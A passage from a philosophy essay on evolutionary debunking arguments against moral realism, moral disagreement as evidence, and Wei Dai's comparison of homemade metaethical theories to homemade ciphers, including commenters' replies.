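4. If realists say instead that selection favoured people who could detect the truths, they are making a scientific claim, and a simpler explanation is available. Parents who thought they ought to feed their children fed them, and this helped the children survive whether or not the thought was true.

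Careful reflection doesn't solve the problem, because a person can judge one intuition only by relying on others, which selection has shaped too. *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* (Irikefe) reports that Robert Cummins and other critics raise a similar worry about philosophical intuitions in general. *Reflections on reflective equilibrium* (Cummins, 1998) calls reflective equilibrium a familiar scientific method with a new name, since scientists also revise theories to fit their data and sometimes reject data as noise. But scientists can usually check the instruments that produce their data.

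People can sometimes discover that an intuition is unreliable without knowing the right answer, just as a cook would stop trusting scales that gave different weights for the same bag of flour. Knight cites an experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which professional philosophers judged moral cases differently depending on the order and wording of the cases. Expertise and time for reflection did not reduce the effect. Judgements that change in this way deserve less trust. But scales that always read 100 grams too high would still be consistent, and an intuition that evolution gave everyone could be consistently wrong in the same way.

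Peter Singer uses evolution to discredit only some moral intuitions. Most people think it wrong to push the man off the bridge but permissible to divert the trolley. Singer suggests that our ancestors evolved a strong reaction to violence at close range, but not to killing with a railway switch, which became possible only recently. He thinks this difference has no moral importance, so he would disregard the reaction. His explanation may be right, but his judgment that the difference has no moral importance is another intuition, and some people think it matters a great deal whether someone kills with his own hands.

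Realists have several replies to Street. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to step 4's detection claim are flawed, so the claim is less implausible than most people think. It is easiest to believe if moral facts are facts about people's interests, as in Railton's theory, because someone who could tell when a neighbour was being treated badly would have been a better ally, and so more likely to have allies of her own. Street replies that these realists had to use their evolved judgements to decide which natural facts are the moral ones.

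Other realists avoid the coincidence by starting from a particular moral claim, such as that pain is usually bad. They argue that if the claim is true, evolution has led us to a truth without aiming at it, because it made injuries painful and also made us think pain is bad. If the claim is false, most people's values are hopelessly wrong, and realists have reason to despair whether or not evolution shaped those values. They conclude that evolution creates no additional problem for realism.

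But this reply would work for other beliefs too. Suppose evolution made people think that only members of their own tribe matter. A tribesman could assume that this belief is true, observe that evolution led him to it, and conclude that evolution had made him a reliable judge. Realists can answer that his belief, unlike the belief about pain, conflicts with many other things people think, such as that pain is equally bad whoever feels it. But then they are again comparing intuitions with each other.

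Defenders of a value system can add that nobody can check all of their senses at once without using them. But sight and touch work in different ways, so their agreement is some evidence that both are accurate. Natural selection would also have favored accurate senses, because an ancestor who failed to see a cliff was likely to fall off it. Nobody has found an equally clear penalty for being wrong about what is valuable.

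Street herself rejects realism. If what is valuable depends on people's own attitudes, there is no independent truth for evolution to have led them away from. This might appeal to someone who wants to base morality on desires, but it leaves unclear why everyone's desires should count equally. Evolution probably inclined people to favour their own children over strangers, and on this view people's attitudes determine what is valuable.

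### When does agreement count as evidence?

If several people read the same thermometer and report the same temperature, the best explanation is usually that they read it correctly. Their agreement is worth much less if all but one of them copied the answer. Suppose five people have to answer a yes-or-no question:

| Chance that each person is right | Chance that the majority is right, if they judge independently | Chance that the majority is right, if four copy the fifth |
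|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 70% |
| 40% | 32% | 40% |

So agreement adds support only if people judge at least partly independently and are right more often than not. In the second row, asking more people makes the group's answer less likely to be right.

Most people learn their values from the people around them, so a whole village's approval of a rule may be little better as evidence than one person's. The values that Curry and colleagues found across 60 societies are harder to dismiss, since many of those societies had little contact with each other. But these societies all had to solve similar problems of cooperation, which explains why they would praise loyalty and courage even if nothing were morally right. We also can't tell which row of the table describes moral judgement without some other way to find out the right answers.

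Moral disagreement might be evidence against moral facts. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that differences between moral codes are better explained by people's ways of life than by some people perceiving moral facts poorly. He thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. Realists can reply that many moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts or from different circumstances. Two villages might share the principle that nobody should starve while others have plenty, but need different rules about grain. Self-interest explains other disagreements, as when slave owners defended slavery. Scientists also disagree about the early universe without concluding that there are no facts about it.

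These replies probably account for much moral disagreement, but some remains among people who know the same facts, have little to gain and have thought about the question for years. Most professional philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey favoured moral realism, but they were much more evenly divided about what makes conduct right. About 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32% favoured deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, and 31% favoured consequentialism, which judges by results alone. Some chose more than one.

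The view that correct values are those that best satisfy aggregate desires is a form of consequentialism, and many consequentialists think something else counts instead, such as happiness. So only a minority of philosophers can hold it. This is weak evidence against the view, because philosophers read the same books and influence one another, and nobody has an independent record of how often they are right about ethics. But it is a reason to doubt anyone who says one of these theories is obviously correct.

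### Ciphers and moral theories

Wei Dai's *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (November 2025) makes a similar point by comparing philosophy with cryptography. When Wei Dai was an intern at a software company, his boss asked him to break a pseudorandom number generator that another department had invented. Such a program's output should be unpredictable to anyone without its secret key. He had no experience with this kind of attack, but he soon found a way to predict its output, and the inventor gave up. Cryptographers see this so often that they warn each other not to rely on ciphers of their own design.

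Wei Dai thinks people should be just as wary of relying on their own theories of what values are. He objects to being confident enough in such a theory to base something of great consequence on it, not to inventing one. He was thinking mainly of AI researchers, whose systems might depend on assumptions about values that turn out to be false.

The warning is harder to teach in philosophy, he says, because a critic can rarely show an author conclusively that a theory fails. The intern's prediction of the next number was either right or wrong. A critic of the aggregate-desire view can show only that it has an unwelcome implication, for example that a popular ban on a minority religion would be right. The critic takes this as a reason to reject the view, but a defender can accept the implication and keep the view, which philosophers call biting the bullet. Both are reasoning validly. Cryptographers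 can also use established ciphers that have survived years of attack, whereas philosophers have no theory that they all accept.

One commenter asked whether the analogy holds, since every well-studied theory in metaethics has known problems. Wei Dai answered that the two fields have overconfidence in common. This seems right, because if three philosophers are each 90% sure of theories that contradict one another, at most one of them is right, so on average they should have been no more than about 33% sure.

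Another commenter denied that disagreement alone is a reason for doubt, and recommended asking where the conflicting intuitions came from. He suspected that philosophers believe some things are really wrong because societies reward strong moral beliefs. He found it hard to imagine how the truth of this belief could have caused anyone to hold it, which is close to Harman's argument. But the opposing intuition, that all facts are natural facts, also has causes, such as a scientific education, and he would need to examine those just as carefully.

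Commenters also disagreed about "biting the bullet", or accepting a moral theory's counterintuitive conclusions. One thought that some people do it to show that emotion doesn't sway them, and that this makes little sense in ethics, where reactions such as repugnance are much of the evidence. Another had seen people defend their first intuitions just as confidently.

The most ambitious proposal came from a commenter who wanted to avoid philosophy and rely on science, especially the study of how moral psychology evolved, because scientists have an accepted way of telling one another that they are wrong. He admitted that evolutionary hypotheses are easy to invent but slow and expensive to test. A greater difficulty is that facts about psychology don't establish norms. If psychologists confirmed that people evolved to care more about relatives than strangers, that would not show whether people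 *ought* to. The commenter, who called his position naturalism, could reply that moral facts are among the facts psychologists study, but no experiment would show which ones they are. Psychology is more useful for finding out what people want, or which judgements depend on the order of the questions.

Critics also doubted that people who took Wei Dai's advice would do any better. One predicted that they would go along with those around them, which in rural China in 1880 would have meant binding their daughters' feet. Another said that many people's values come from what they were taught as children, so established views are not necessarily safer than new ones. He also asked what people should do when they cannot wait for more research before deciding.

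Wei Dai partly answers this with his first suggestion, which is to look for plans that would turn out acceptably under every plausible theory of what values are. The same approach works for moral rules. In the village of small farmers, the rule against stealing satisfies people's desires, protects their property and encourages honesty. People with very different theories can therefore support it without agreeing on which theory is correct or proving any of them.

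However, another commenter observed that moral theories mostly agree about everyday situations and disagree about unfamiliar ones. The approach therefore helps less with questions such as whether to count the desires of women whose village taught them not to want land. Somebody also has to decide which theories are plausible enough to include. If error theory is included, then under at least one theory no rule is right, not even the rule against stealing.
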